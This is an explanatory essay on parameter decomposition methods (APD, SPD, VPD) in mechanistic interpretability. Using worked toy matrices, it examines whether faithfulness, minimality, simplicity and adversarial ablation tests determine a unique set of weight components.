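# Are the components of a weight decomposition unique? Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity in parameter decomposition

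## Splitting a network's weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for splitting a trained neural network's parameters into components. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are weights, stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. The network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, in which each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The lists that pass between the matrices are the network's activations. Even a small network has too many weights for anyone to read. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) studies a language model with about 67 million parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

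Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network computes by examining its internals, and they want to split its weights into parts that a person can study one at a time. The architecture offers some ready-made parts, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. These are poor units, because one neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and one computation often runs across many neurons or even several layers. Parameter decomposition ignores these boundaries. It treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for vectors that add up to it, each of which should ideally do one job. An optimiser finds these vectors by minimising a score that the researchers chose, so the parts may reflect that score rather than the network.

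### Rank-one pieces, superposition and ablation

The simplest part of a matrix is an outer product, the table made by multiplying every entry of a column of numbers U by every entry of a row of numbers V. It has rank one. Applied to an input, it outputs U scaled by how strongly the input points along V, so V is the read vector and U the write vector. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it.

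Here is a matrix that turns three inputs into two numbers:

```
W  =  | 1   0   -0.6 |
      | 0   1   -0.8 |
```

Its rank is two, so two pieces suffice, one for each row:

```
| 1   0   -0.6 |     | 0   0    0   |
| 0   0    0   |  +  | 0   1   -0.8 |
```

But three pieces, one for each column, add up to W just as well:

```
| 1   0   0 |     | 0   0   0 |     | 0   0   -0.6 |
| 0   0   0 |  +  | 0   1   0 |  +  | 0   0   -0.8 |
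```

Both sums equal the same matrix, but the data may give a reason to prefer one. Suppose that only one of the three inputs is ever non-zero at a time, and that each is non-zero equally often. The column split then needs only one piece at a time, since the other two pieces read only zeros. The row split needs one piece when the first or second input is non-zero and two when the third is, for an average of one and a third. The column split therefore has more pieces in total but uses fewer on average. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could never produce the column split, because the number of pieces it yields is at most the rank of the matrix. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out this limit in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the paper that began this line of work.

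The matrix also shows superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here three inputs share a two-dimensional space, so they overlap. A network can work despite this overlap if inputs are sparse and a later step removes the resulting errors. In the toy model of superposition, a standard test case, the network applies W, then applies W with its rows and columns swapped, and then sets every negative number to zero. With only the first input active, at strength 1, the two multiplications give 1, 0 and −0.6, and the last step changes the −0.6 to 0.

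Ablating a piece means multiplying it by a number below one, and multiplying by zero removes it. Ablation tests whether the network uses a piece on a given input. If the output stays the same after ablation, the network did not need the piece on that input.

### From three criteria to four

Braun and colleagues ask for a set of parameter components, each of them a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, so that a single component can extend over several matrices. They state three criteria:

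- Faithfulness: the components sum to the parameters of the original network.
- Minimality: as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input from its training distribution.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The motivation is the minimum description length principle, that the best description of some data is the shortest. Without simplicity, the whole network can count as one large component, which is perfectly faithful and is the only component needed on any input. Without minimality, each weight could be its own component, which is faithful and simple but explains nothing. Without faithfulness, the components might have no connection to the original weights, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. If a decomposition meets all three criteria, Braun and colleagues think its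 components can justifiably be called the network's mechanisms.

The 2026 paper distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Parameter faithfulness is the earlier condition that the components sum to the network's weights. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that, on any input, any combination of the components that the network does not need can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Two components might cancel each other, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. Under mechanistic faithfulness, both count as needed.

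Braun and colleagues had already stated the stricter condition before 2026. They considered it computationally intractable to check directly, since partial ablations come in infinitely many combinations, so they did not. The three methods differ largely in how they approximate that check.

### APD, SPD and VPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method of the January 2025 paper, starts with a fixed number of components, each as large as the network, and penalises any difference between their sum and the real weights. For each input, it uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component influences the output. It then runs the network on only the k components with the highest estimates and penalises any departure from the original output. In practice, a whole batch of inputs shares the limit set by k. APD also penalises the rank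 of the components in use, through a smooth substitute that gradient descent can minimise. The influence estimates can be wrong about the effect of removing a component, because a gradient describes small changes. The researcher also has to choose k beforehand, though nobody knows how many mechanisms an input uses in a real network. Memory use grows with every full-sized component, and the paper applies APD only to toy models.

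*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of this machinery. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, whose number can exceed the rank of the matrix. SPD needs no separate simplicity term, because every subcomponent already has rank one and lies in a single matrix. Instead of using gradient estimates, SPD trains a small predictor for each subcomponent. The predictor outputs a causal importance between 0 and 1, which estimates how much of the subcomponent is needed to preserve the network's output on the current input. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its causal importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A subcomponent with importance 1 is left unchanged, and one with importance 0 can be scaled down by any amount. Over many training steps, the random draws sample the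 space of partial ablations. The predictors could avoid this penalty by outputting 1 for every subcomponent, so a further penalty pushes the importances towards zero. Mechanisms that need more than one rank, or that span several matrices, appear as groups of subcomponents that are important on the same inputs. In the paper's toy models, these groups could be identified by inspection.

Random ablations test the average case, which can look good even when a few combinations do great damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without a safeguard against this, they could find permitted ablations that left the output worse than random. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method of their April 2026 paper, therefore keeps the random ablations and adds others that a second optimiser tunes to be as harmful as the predicted importances allow. VPD also adds a frequency penalty, because low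 rank does not fully ensure simplicity. A rank-one subcomponent can carry two unrelated computations that never occur together, and minimality does not favour separating them. The frequency penalty is slightly higher for one subcomponent that matters on half of all inputs than for two that matter on a quarter each. VPD puts whatever the subcomponents leave out of a matrix into a remainder, which makes the sum exact. It treats this remainder as never needed and penalises its size. VPD also replaces SPD's many small importance predictors with a single transformer that takes in activations from the whole network.

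VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents for 24 matrices in the 67-million-parameter model. About 10,000 stayed alive, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one millionth. An average of 205 had non-zero importance at each token position (the decomposition's L0).

Each method minimises a weighted sum of its terms, with coefficients that the researcher sets. In a footnote to the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that the properties can compete, so in practice one has to quantify how much one cares about each. The best-scoring decomposition is therefore the best compromise for the chosen coefficients, which determine, for example, how much output error is worth accepting to use one fewer component per input. No measurement of the network determines these coefficients. Braun and colleagues describe one of theirs as setting the resolution of the decomposition, and in the VPD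 paper Bushnaq and colleagues write that they have no reason to believe their measures of simplicity are optimal.

### Discovered or imposed

The same doubt applies to older interpretability methods. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. A transcoder also uses a sparse dictionary, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it approximates the computation between them. Braun and colleagues write that dictionary methods, among other faults, do not seem to identify canonical units of analysis, and parameter decomposition should be held to the same standard.

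The components are discovered if the network and its data determine them, so that anyone who applied the criteria competently would arrive at the same set, up to harmless changes such as reordering the components, or doubling a write vector and halving its read vector. Such a decomposition is called identifiable. The components are imposed if they depend instead on the choice of criterion, the weight on a penalty, or the optimiser's random seed. One network could contain both kinds. Braun and colleagues introduce the idea of a "unique set of mechanisms" only conditionally, with an "if", and the VPD paper acknowledges in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy models.

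Two decompositions of one network can differ for three reasons, and the reasons bear on the question differently.

A single objective may have several optima. One toy model in the SPD paper contains a two-by-two identity matrix, which SPD splits into two rank-one subcomponents. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane give such a pair, and almost every input needs both subcomponents, so the objective hardly distinguishes one pair from another. The choice of pair matters little here, because grouping the two subcomponents gives back the identity matrix. If no grouping removes the differences between optima, the criteria do not determine a unique decomposition.

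Two methods may have different objectives. APD and SPD both decomposed a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, but they gave different results for its output matrix. APD found 100 components, roughly one for each input feature, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that behave as one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure beforehand which result to expect. They now believe that SPD's is correct and that APD's came from a poor choice of k. They may be right, but k is part of APD's objective, and researchers have to choose it. Rerunning either method will not resolve this kind of difference, which requires an argument about which objective is better.

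The optimiser may also fail to reach an optimum, in which case the difference comes from training and is not evidence about the network. Such failures are hard to recognise. Braun and colleagues built a network by hand out of four separate sets of neurons, so the right answer was known, and APD recovered it only approximately, in an example that they say they picked from many runs. Small changes of settings led to large differences. They suggest that APD trains badly on hand-built networks, but also that its simplicity penalty may be too heavy on weights that stand alone in a layer. A better optimiser would find the four sets if the problem is in training, but would converge more closely on the wrong answer if the problem is the penalty. When two runs with the same objective end at clearly different losses, the worse one has not reached the optimum. Equal losses are less conclusive, because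 both runs may have stalled, and a change of seed can lead either to another optimum or to another place to get stuck.

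## What the sum condition leaves open and what the ablation test rules out

The number of optima an objective has depends on how much its criteria constrain the components, and the sum condition constrains them very little. With full-sized components, as in APD, a researcher could choose all but one at random and still satisfy the condition by setting the last to the network's weights minus the others. A rank-one component cannot equal an arbitrary difference, but the condition still leaves a great deal of freedom in choosing rank-one components.

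### Mixing the pieces of a matrix

Set the write vectors of a matrix's rank-one pieces side by side as the columns of a table U, and the read vectors as the columns of a table V. The pieces then add up to the product UVᵀ, where the T means that V has its rows and columns swapped. Now take any invertible matrix R, which is a square matrix whose effect a second matrix, R⁻¹, undoes. Placing the two in the middle changes nothing:

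```
U Vᵀ  =  (U R)(R⁻¹ Vᵀ)
```

The columns of UR are new write vectors, each a mixture of the old ones, and the rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ are the matching read vectors. The new pieces can be very different from the old ones, yet they add up to the same matrix. The set of pieces stays the same only if R just reorders them or rescales their read and write vectors.

For the two-by-two identity matrix, the rotations among these R produce all the perpendicular pairs. Other choices of R produce skewed pairs. Any two write vectors will do, provided they do not lie on one line, because matching read vectors always exist. With write vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance:

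```
| 1  0 |     | 1  -1 |     | 0  1 |
| 0  1 |  =  | 0   0 |  +  | 0  1 |
```

A real network has far more of this freedom. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, each attention layer has a 768 × 768 value matrix, and VPD started with 1,024 pieces for it, containing 1,572,864 numbers in total. Matching every entry of the matrix imposes 589,824 equations, which leaves 983,040 numbers free, and harmless rescaling accounts for only 1,024 of them. VPD's remainder loosens the condition further, because the sum then constrains the pieces only through the penalty on the remainder's size.

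Singular value decomposition avoids the problem by requiring the write vectors to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the read vectors. Only one set satisfies this, apart from signs, if the pieces differ in strength, but if they are equally strong, as in the identity matrix, every perpendicular pair does. The requirement also has no basis in how a network uses its weights. A network in superposition has overlapping directions, which cannot all be perpendicular. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, compared SPD with an approximation built from singular vectors, on a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier copy of a token and predict what followed it. SPD matched the full model's output with fewer pieces, so the unique decomposition was not the most economical one.

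### When a factorisation is provably unique

Mathematicians have proved uniqueness for several related problems, always using a condition beyond the sum. One such problem concerns three-way tensors, which are stacks of matrices. Suppose every matrix in the stack is a sum of the same n rank-one pieces, in proportions that vary from matrix to matrix. For a set of vectors, let k be the largest number such that every k of them are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved that the pieces are unique up to order and scale if the values of k for the write vectors, the read vectors and the proportions add up to at least 2n + 2.

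A single matrix is a stack of one. Its write vectors and read vectors can contribute at most n each, and its one set of proportions at most 1, so the total is at most 2n + 1, one short of the bound. Adding a second matrix made from the same pieces in different proportions can be enough to make the decomposition unique, because an R that preserves one sum will generally change the other.

According to *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025), algorithms that arrange a network's derivatives into a tensor can use this uniqueness result to recover the weights up to trivial ambiguities. Parameter decomposition also produces something like a stack of matrices, because masking the pieces differently on each input gives a different matrix each time. But the network supplies only one of those matrices, its own weights. The decomposition constructs the others, and each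 of them only has to give the right output on one input. Kruskal's theorem does not apply here because it requires the matrices to be known beforehand.

Sparsity can also make a decomposition unique. In sparse dictionary learning, every data vector is a combination of a few entries from a fixed dictionary, and the task is to recover both the dictionary and the combinations. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which both are unique up to natural symmetries. When these conditions hold, any algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit must have found the original dictionary. A later paper, *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), covers noisy data and notes in a footnote that deep learning models have few such guarantees.

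These theorems are the closest analogues of the minimality criterion, but they assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data. One purpose of parameter decomposition is to find out whether a network's weights have a comparable sparse origin.

A third group of results concerns whether a network's behaviour determines its weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, outside certain exceptional cases, two networks whose neurons set negative numbers to zero have the same weights if they compute the same function, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The theorem does not address how to divide known weights into components, which is the problem in parameter decomposition.

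No comparable theorem seems to exist for parameter decomposition. The APD, SPD and VPD papers do not offer one. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has "an entire space of optimal parameter components". A small example shows that any such theorem would need conditions on the data as well as the network.

### Three inputs in a plane

Let the network be a single matrix, the two-by-two identity, so that the correct output is always the input itself. The data consist of three equally frequent inputs, which are arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart:

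```
x1 = (1, 0)     x2 = (-0.5, 0.866)     x3 = (-0.5, -0.866)
```

The three input vectors add up to zero. Their dot product x·y, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 1 when x and y are the same input and −0.5 when they are different inputs.

One way to split the matrix is to give each input its own piece, with that input as both the read vector and the write vector. On x1, the piece x1x1ᵀ outputs x1 scaled by x1·x1 = 1, which is x1. The same holds for the other two inputs, so a single piece reproduces the matrix's output on each input, and L0 is 1. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the identity, so the sum condition requires a remainder of −0.5 times the identity, which is labelled unneeded on every input. A penalty on the remainder's size would not prevent this, because two extra pieces that are never needed could add up to −0.5 times the identity instead.

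This split satisfies the sum condition with rank-one pieces and needs as few of them per input as possible. But it is a lookup table that pairs each input with its output. A sparse dictionary method given these three vectors would return the same three directions, and if it could use only one direction per input, that answer would be unique. So a decomposition can be unique and still describe the data rather than the network.

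The ablation test is what rules the table out. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues state the test as a condition on masks, the numbers that multiply the pieces. If g is a piece's causal importance on an input, its mask is

```
m  =  g + (1 - g) r
```

and the output must stay the same for every choice of r between 0 and 1, made separately for each piece. For an unneeded piece, g is 0 and the mask is simply r.

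On x1, the lookup table gives importance 0 to the pieces for x2 and x3 and to the remainder. These three parts output −0.5 times x2, −0.5 times x3 and −0.5 times x1, which add up to zero, so the output is correct whether all three are kept or all three are removed. The permitted masks for the three parts fill a cube. A test that removes all three at once checks one corner, and the sum condition guarantees the opposite corner, where all three are kept. At the other six corners, where only one or two are removed, the error has length 0.5, half the length of the correct output.

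L0 has a lower limit for any split that passes, because each rank-one piece is needed on at least two of the three inputs. A piece with write vector u and read vector v outputs u scaled by v·x on an input x. Nothing follows the matrix in this network, so removing the piece changes the final output by that amount. The piece is unneeded on x only if v·x is zero, meaning v is perpendicular to x. No two of the three inputs lie on the same line through the origin, so in a plane v can be perpendicular to at most one of them.

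The remainder must be unneeded on all three inputs, so it must output zero on each. A two-by-two matrix that outputs zero for inputs in two different directions is the zero matrix, so there is no remainder and the pieces alone must add up to the identity. Because the identity has rank two, this takes at least two pieces. Each piece is used at least twice, which makes at least four uses over three inputs, so L0 is at least 4/3.

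To reach 4/3, a split must have exactly two pieces, each with a read vector perpendicular to one input. They cannot both be perpendicular to the same input, because they would then read along the same line and their sum would have rank one. Suppose that the first piece ignores x2 and the second ignores x1. The first piece must then reproduce x1 on its own, so its write vector points along x1, and the second piece's write vector points along x2 for the same reason. This fixes both pieces completely:

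```
| 1  0.577 |     | 0  -0.577 |
| 0  0     |  +  | 0   1     |
```

Input x1 needs the first piece and x2 needs the second. Input x3 equals −x1 − x2, so it needs both. That makes four uses over three inputs, which is the minimum. Starting from x1 and x3, or from x2 and x3, gives two other splits with the same L0:

| Inputs taken as the basis | Pieces needed on x1 | on x2 | on x3 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
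| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

Together, the ablation test and minimality reduce a continuous range of possible splits to three. Almost every perpendicular pair of pieces has an L0 of 2, and the lowest L0 such a pair can reach is 5/3, when one axis lies along an input.

But the three solutions are different, and there is no basis in the network for preferring one. Rotating the plane by 120 degrees turns each solution into the next and leaves the network and the set of inputs unchanged. A criterion that treats the inputs alike and does not depend on the choice of coordinates therefore cannot select one of the three. VPD's frequency penalty, for example, cannot distinguish them because every piece in all three solutions is needed on two thirds of the inputs. Merging the two pieces in any of the solutions gives back the identity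 matrix, but whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily rank is penalized.

Unequal input frequencies can break the tie, because the L0 of each solution is 1 plus the frequency of the input that needs both pieces. With frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the best split is the one in which the rarest input needs both, and its L0 is 1.2. If a different input becomes the rarest, the best components change even though the network's weights stay the same.

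### A continuous tie

The three-input tie is discrete, but a small change in the data produces a continuous one. Keep the identity matrix, and suppose that the first entry of the input is always active, with varying strength, while the second is active on a tenth of the inputs, also with varying strength. For any number c, the matrix splits like this:

```
| 1  0 |     | 1  c |     | 0  -c |
| 0  1 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 0   1 |
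```

The right-hand piece reads only the second entry, so it is needed on a tenth of the inputs. The left-hand piece reads the first entry plus c times the second, which is non-zero on practically every input. L0 is therefore 1.1 for every value of c. No split can have a lower L0, because any piece that doesn't read the second entry alone is needed on practically every input. The rank and the frequency of use are also the same for every c, so the criteria don't favor c = 0, the split that keeps the two entries apart and that most people would choose.

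This happens because every input that needs the rare piece also needs the common one. The common piece can therefore take over part of what the rare piece reads, and the rare piece can correct for the change, without either being used more often. If each piece were needed on some inputs where the other was not, mixing them would usually raise L0. Grouping may not resolve this either, because a method that groups pieces by joint use would be unlikely to merge two with such different patterns of use.

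Real decompositions contain very common pieces. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, one subcomponent of the query matrix was causally important at 96.7 per cent of token positions, and one in the key matrix at 99.8 per cent. Where a rarer subcomponent of either matrix is needed, the common one is usually needed too. The tie is exact only if the rare piece has an activation of exactly zero on all other inputs. Under superposition, its activation on those inputs would include some noise, and a large c would carry that noise into a direction where it might affect the output. The ablation test would then limit the size of c but not determine its value.

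### Lookup tables and combined explanations

The lookup table in the plane is a small case of an argument Bushnaq and colleagues make about networks in general. For each data point, they invent a low-rank component that makes the network give the right output on that point, and assign it importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. They then add one more component, equal to the network's weights minus all the invented ones, with importance 0 on every point. The components add up to the weights, and exactly one is needed on each data point. Constructing them requires only the network's outputs, not its internals, and they would be useless on a new input.

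This decomposition would pass a test that only required all unneeded components to be removable together. It fails when they must be removable in any combination, because a component invented for one point generally interferes with others. The main issue is components that cancel each other, which the stricter test counts as needed. In the plane, the two surplus pieces and the remainder cancel in the same way on every input, and only this cancellation lets the table reproduce the right output when all of it is switched on.

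Under the stricter test, explanations of single inputs can also be combined. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and a second set explains its output on another, the union of the two sets must give approximately the right output on both, because each set only gains components that were optional for its own input. The lookup table's explanations don't combine this way. The first piece explains x1 and the second explains x2, but applying both together to x1 gives x1 − 0.5·x2. In the two-piece split based on x1 and x2, the union of the two explanations is the identity matrix, which gives the right output on x1, x2 and x3.

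Bushnaq and colleagues hope to use this to move from explaining single inputs to explaining narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model. They are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for that.

How much the test excludes depends on the data. If x3 never occurred in the example, the split based on x1 and x2 would be a lookup table, with one piece for each input and an L0 of 1, and it would pass the test without error. The same construction works in higher dimensions whenever the inputs to a matrix are linearly independent. Each input can then be given a read vector perpendicular to all the other inputs, so that each piece responds only to its own input. A matrix with 768 input dimensions therefore admits a lookup table for up to 768 linearly independent inputs. The test becomes more restrictive when inputs outnumber dimensions, as they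 do by far in a large body of text.

Christensen and Smith used SPD to decompose the language model GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model's behaviour, training can write new computation into the unused components. The resulting circuit may be smaller than the model's own, and so score better on minimality, but explain a computation that the model does not perform. They therefore added losses that replace only a random selection of layers at a time, so that no subcomponent can depend on particular others being present. The final decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing a few of them in the original model selectively reduced the probability of the right sport. This is evidence that those directions matter to the model's predictions, but not that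 they are the only way to divide the model.

### Does extra capacity produce extra components?

If the ablation test prevents lookup tables, a method that uses it should not split its components into ever narrower ones when it has room for more. Dictionary methods are known to do this, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why VPD should not. Suppose a mechanism properly consists of two subcomponents, and training replaces them with many, all in the same two-dimensional space and each aligned with a different activation vector from the data. Only one at a time would count as important. But under random or adversarial masks, many of the others would be partly switched on, and the output would become too large and point the wrong way. The three pieces in the plane behave similarly, giving 1.5 times the right answer when applied to x1 without the remainder.

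To test the prediction, they ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the number of subcomponents in their main decomposition, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition used a different threshold. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction. They compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder, one that predicts the output of a single layer and one that writes to several layers at once, each with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 entries. The number of alive entries in the transcoders rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

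This is good evidence that VPD does not use all the capacity it is given, but weaker evidence that the ablation test is the reason. Transcoders differ from VPD in more than the test, since they replace a layer with a new function instead of dividing the existing weights. An experiment that varied capacity with and without the test would separate the two explanations. The VPD paper includes a run without adversarial ablations, but at only one capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues also report the same qualitative pattern in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD, which suggests that random ablations may be enough to produce it.

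The number of components can stay the same even when the components themselves change. All three solutions in the plane have two pieces, so the count cannot distinguish them. A second check in the paper has the same limitation. It matches the subcomponents of a small decomposition to those of a larger one by the direction of their write vectors, and treats more than one match as a sign of splitting. Of the entries in the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent had several matches in the larger one. For VPD, going from half to four times the standard capacity, the figure was 2.7 per cent. But VPD's components show low similarity between runs in general, and the check does not count a component with no match as split. The low figure could therefore mean either that components stay whole or that the larger run finds different ones.

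### How strict should the test be?

The arguments against lookup tables assume that the output stays exactly the same under every permitted ablation. No trained decomposition achieves this, so in practice researchers have to decide how much error to allow and how thoroughly to search for it.

In the plane, applying random masks to the lookup table's unneeded parts produces errors that point in all directions and average to zero, so the output is right on average. The average squared error of a single draw is 1/16, while the worst choice of masks gives a squared error of 1/4. The table needs, on average, a third of a piece less per input than the exact two-piece splits. Under random ablations, it therefore beats those splits if the minimality penalty for each needed piece exceeds 3/16. Under worst-case ablations, the penalty must exceed 3/4.

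Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the ablation test should not be as harsh as possible, because of how superposition works. In theoretical models of superposition, a network has more circuits than neurons and uses only a few circuits on any input. The idle circuits still add small errors to the computation, some positive and some negative. The network works because these errors are unrelated and largely cancel. An unrestricted adversary can remove every idle circuit with a negative error and keep every one with a positive error, so that they no longer cancel.

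Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each contribute an error of 0.001 with a random sign. Together they typically produce an error of about 0.1. If the adversary keeps only the circuits with positive errors, the total is about 5. To pass an unlimited test, the decomposition would have to mark thousands of idle circuits as needed, and it would no longer give a short description of what the network does on this input. In a footnote, Bushnaq and colleagues concede that these circuits are somewhat involved in producing the output, but they consider them worth leaving out because their involvement shows only under extremely rare combinations of ablations.

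To fix this, they restrict the adversary when they evaluate a decomposition. It must use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so it cannot tune them to the noise of a single input. This is meant to ensure that it can exploit only systematic faults, where the same ablation does damage on many inputs. Their example is removing a model's knowledge of biology. Someone making this edit would apply one fixed mask and want the model to behave as before on everything else, and such a mask is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text.

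Training uses a scheme that takes less compute. The adversary keeps its masks from one batch to the next and improves them by only three steps each time, with separate masks for every position in the batch. Because the masks carry over to new texts, it is also harder for the adversary to exploit the noise of any one text.

Even with shared masks, the finished decomposition is fragile. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree.

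| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most about 10.8, if the measure is used in its usual direction and with natural logarithms. At 160 steps and beyond, the ablated model is therefore much worse than this uniform model, although the adversary has altered only parts classed as unneeded in the decomposition. Since one set of masks does this across the whole batch, noise tuned to single inputs is not an obvious explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, but they suspect that substantially more is achievable.

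The strictness of the test also depends on the unit it removes. VPD ablates rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them into components only afterwards. If two subcomponents cancel each other on some input, both count as needed there when ablated separately. If they were first grouped into one component, they could be removed together and would count as unneeded. Testing before grouping is therefore stricter than the definition of mechanistic faithfulness requires for full components. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems in practice, and they suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training.

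A researcher has to decide how many steps the adversary takes, which inputs must share a mask, and what counts as one removable unit. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to demand. They propose starting from the intended use, meaning which ablations someone would realistically perform and on which inputs the ablated model has to keep working. Someone who wants to delete one topic from a model could then reasonably set a different test from someone who wants a complete account of its computation, and the two tests could yield different sets of needed components for the same network.

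## How rank, frequency and grouping penalties set the size of a component

The sum condition and the ablation test do not limit how large a component can be, because merging components in a decomposition that passes both produces another that also passes both. How much belongs in one component therefore depends on the measure of simplicity. APD, SPD and VPD use different measures, so they can divide the same weights differently.

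### The cost of rank

Braun and colleagues derive their measure by counting bits. Suppose someone has to report which of C components a network used on one input. Naming one component takes log₂ C bits, because that many yes-or-no answers single out one item among C. Each rank-one piece inside a component takes another α bits, to state how strongly it acted. Two rank-one pieces that always act together cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂ C + 2α as a single component, since one name covers both. The cost of a decomposition on one input is then

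```
log2(C) × (number of active components)  +  α × (total rank of the active components)
```

where the total rank adds up the ranks of a component's matrices in all layers. The first term favours a few large components and the second favours components of low rank. Although α starts out as a number of bits, Braun and colleagues go on to treat it as a setting. At α = 0 the cheapest decomposition is the whole network in one component, and as α grows without limit every component shrinks to rank one.

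APD's smooth substitute for rank is based on singular values, which are the strengths of the pieces that singular value decomposition produces. For a matrix M with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the Schatten-p norm is

```
‖M‖p  =  (σ1^p + σ2^p + ...)^(1/p)        with p at most 1
```

APD penalises the sum inside the brackets, totalled over every matrix of every active component. To avoid a singular value decomposition at every training step, it stores each matrix as a sum of outer products of vectors U and V, and uses the length of U times the length of V in place of each singular value.

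With p close to zero, every non-zero singular value contributes about 1, so the sum is close to the rank. With a larger p, the penalty also depends on the size of the singular values. At p = 0.5, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has a penalty of 1.1, although its rank is 2. Shrinking a component also lowers the penalty without changing its rank. In the toy model of superposition, APD's components were about 7 to 11 per cent too small, and Braun and colleagues suspect a trade-off between this penalty and the accuracy of the output.

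The training procedure also differs from the bit count by fixing the number of active components through k instead of penalizing each one. In practice, α therefore weighs rank against errors in the output and in the sum of the components.

Even exact rank is flawed, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on how a network spreads its computation over layers. In one of their toy networks, all 50 neurons are in a single layer, and a component that computes one function needs a rank-one piece in the matrix leading into the neurons and another in the matrix leading out, for a total rank of 2. In the other, the 50 neurons are divided between two layers. A component that uses neurons from both layers needs such a pair in each, for a total rank of 4, although it computes the same function. APD can still find components that span layers, but the penalty discourages them. Braun and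 colleagues would prefer a measure that does not refer to layers. They tentatively suggest a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely weights can vary without changing a network's performance.

### Should a linear map stay whole?

Braun and colleagues argue that their criteria prevent needless splitting. Their example is a hidden layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix of rank d. They argue that APD's losses would be lowest with a single d-dimensional component, because extra components would prevent the components from summing to the original weights.

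The reason they give is not sufficient. A matrix of rank d is also the sum of d rank-one pieces, in many different ways, so the sum condition permits one component or d of them. The choice depends on the cost. Let each active component cost 1 and each unit of active rank cost λ, which corresponds to α divided by log₂ C. The whole map then costs 1 + λd on every input. If the average input needs s of the d rank-one pieces, the split costs s(1 + λ), which is cheaper when

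```
λ  >  (s - 1) / (d - s)
```

Whether the map stays whole depends on how many of its d pieces the average input needs. When every input needs all d, the split has a higher total penalty than the whole map at any λ, and Braun and colleagues' conclusion holds. When the average input needs 10 pieces out of 100, the split has a lower penalty for any λ above 0.1. When each input needs only one piece, the split has a lower penalty at any positive λ.

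The three inputs spaced 120 degrees apart are an intermediate case. The best splits of the identity matrix that pass the ablation test need 4/3 rank-one pieces per input, so the two options cost:

| λ | Whole map, 1 + 2λ | Best split, 4/3 + (4/3)λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

No other decomposition has a lower penalty. A component of rank two acts on every input in the plane, so any decomposition that contains one has a penalty of at least 1 + 2λ. A decomposition without one needs at least 4/3 rank-one pieces per input.

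In this example, no value of λ produces a unique best decomposition that divides the matrix. When λ is below 1/2, the best decomposition is unique but leaves the matrix undivided. When λ is above 1/2, the three splits described earlier tie for best.

Replacing rank with the Schatten penalty raises the λ at which the preferred decomposition switches, to 0.59 at p = 0.5 and 0.72 at p = 1. Each piece in the three splits has a singular value of about 1.15, compared with 1 for the identity matrix, because the inputs the split is based on are not perpendicular. The Schatten penalty depends on the size of the singular values as well as their number, so the larger values increase the penalty on the split. For λ between 0.5 and 0.59, exact rank and the Schatten penalty favour different decompositions of the same matrix.

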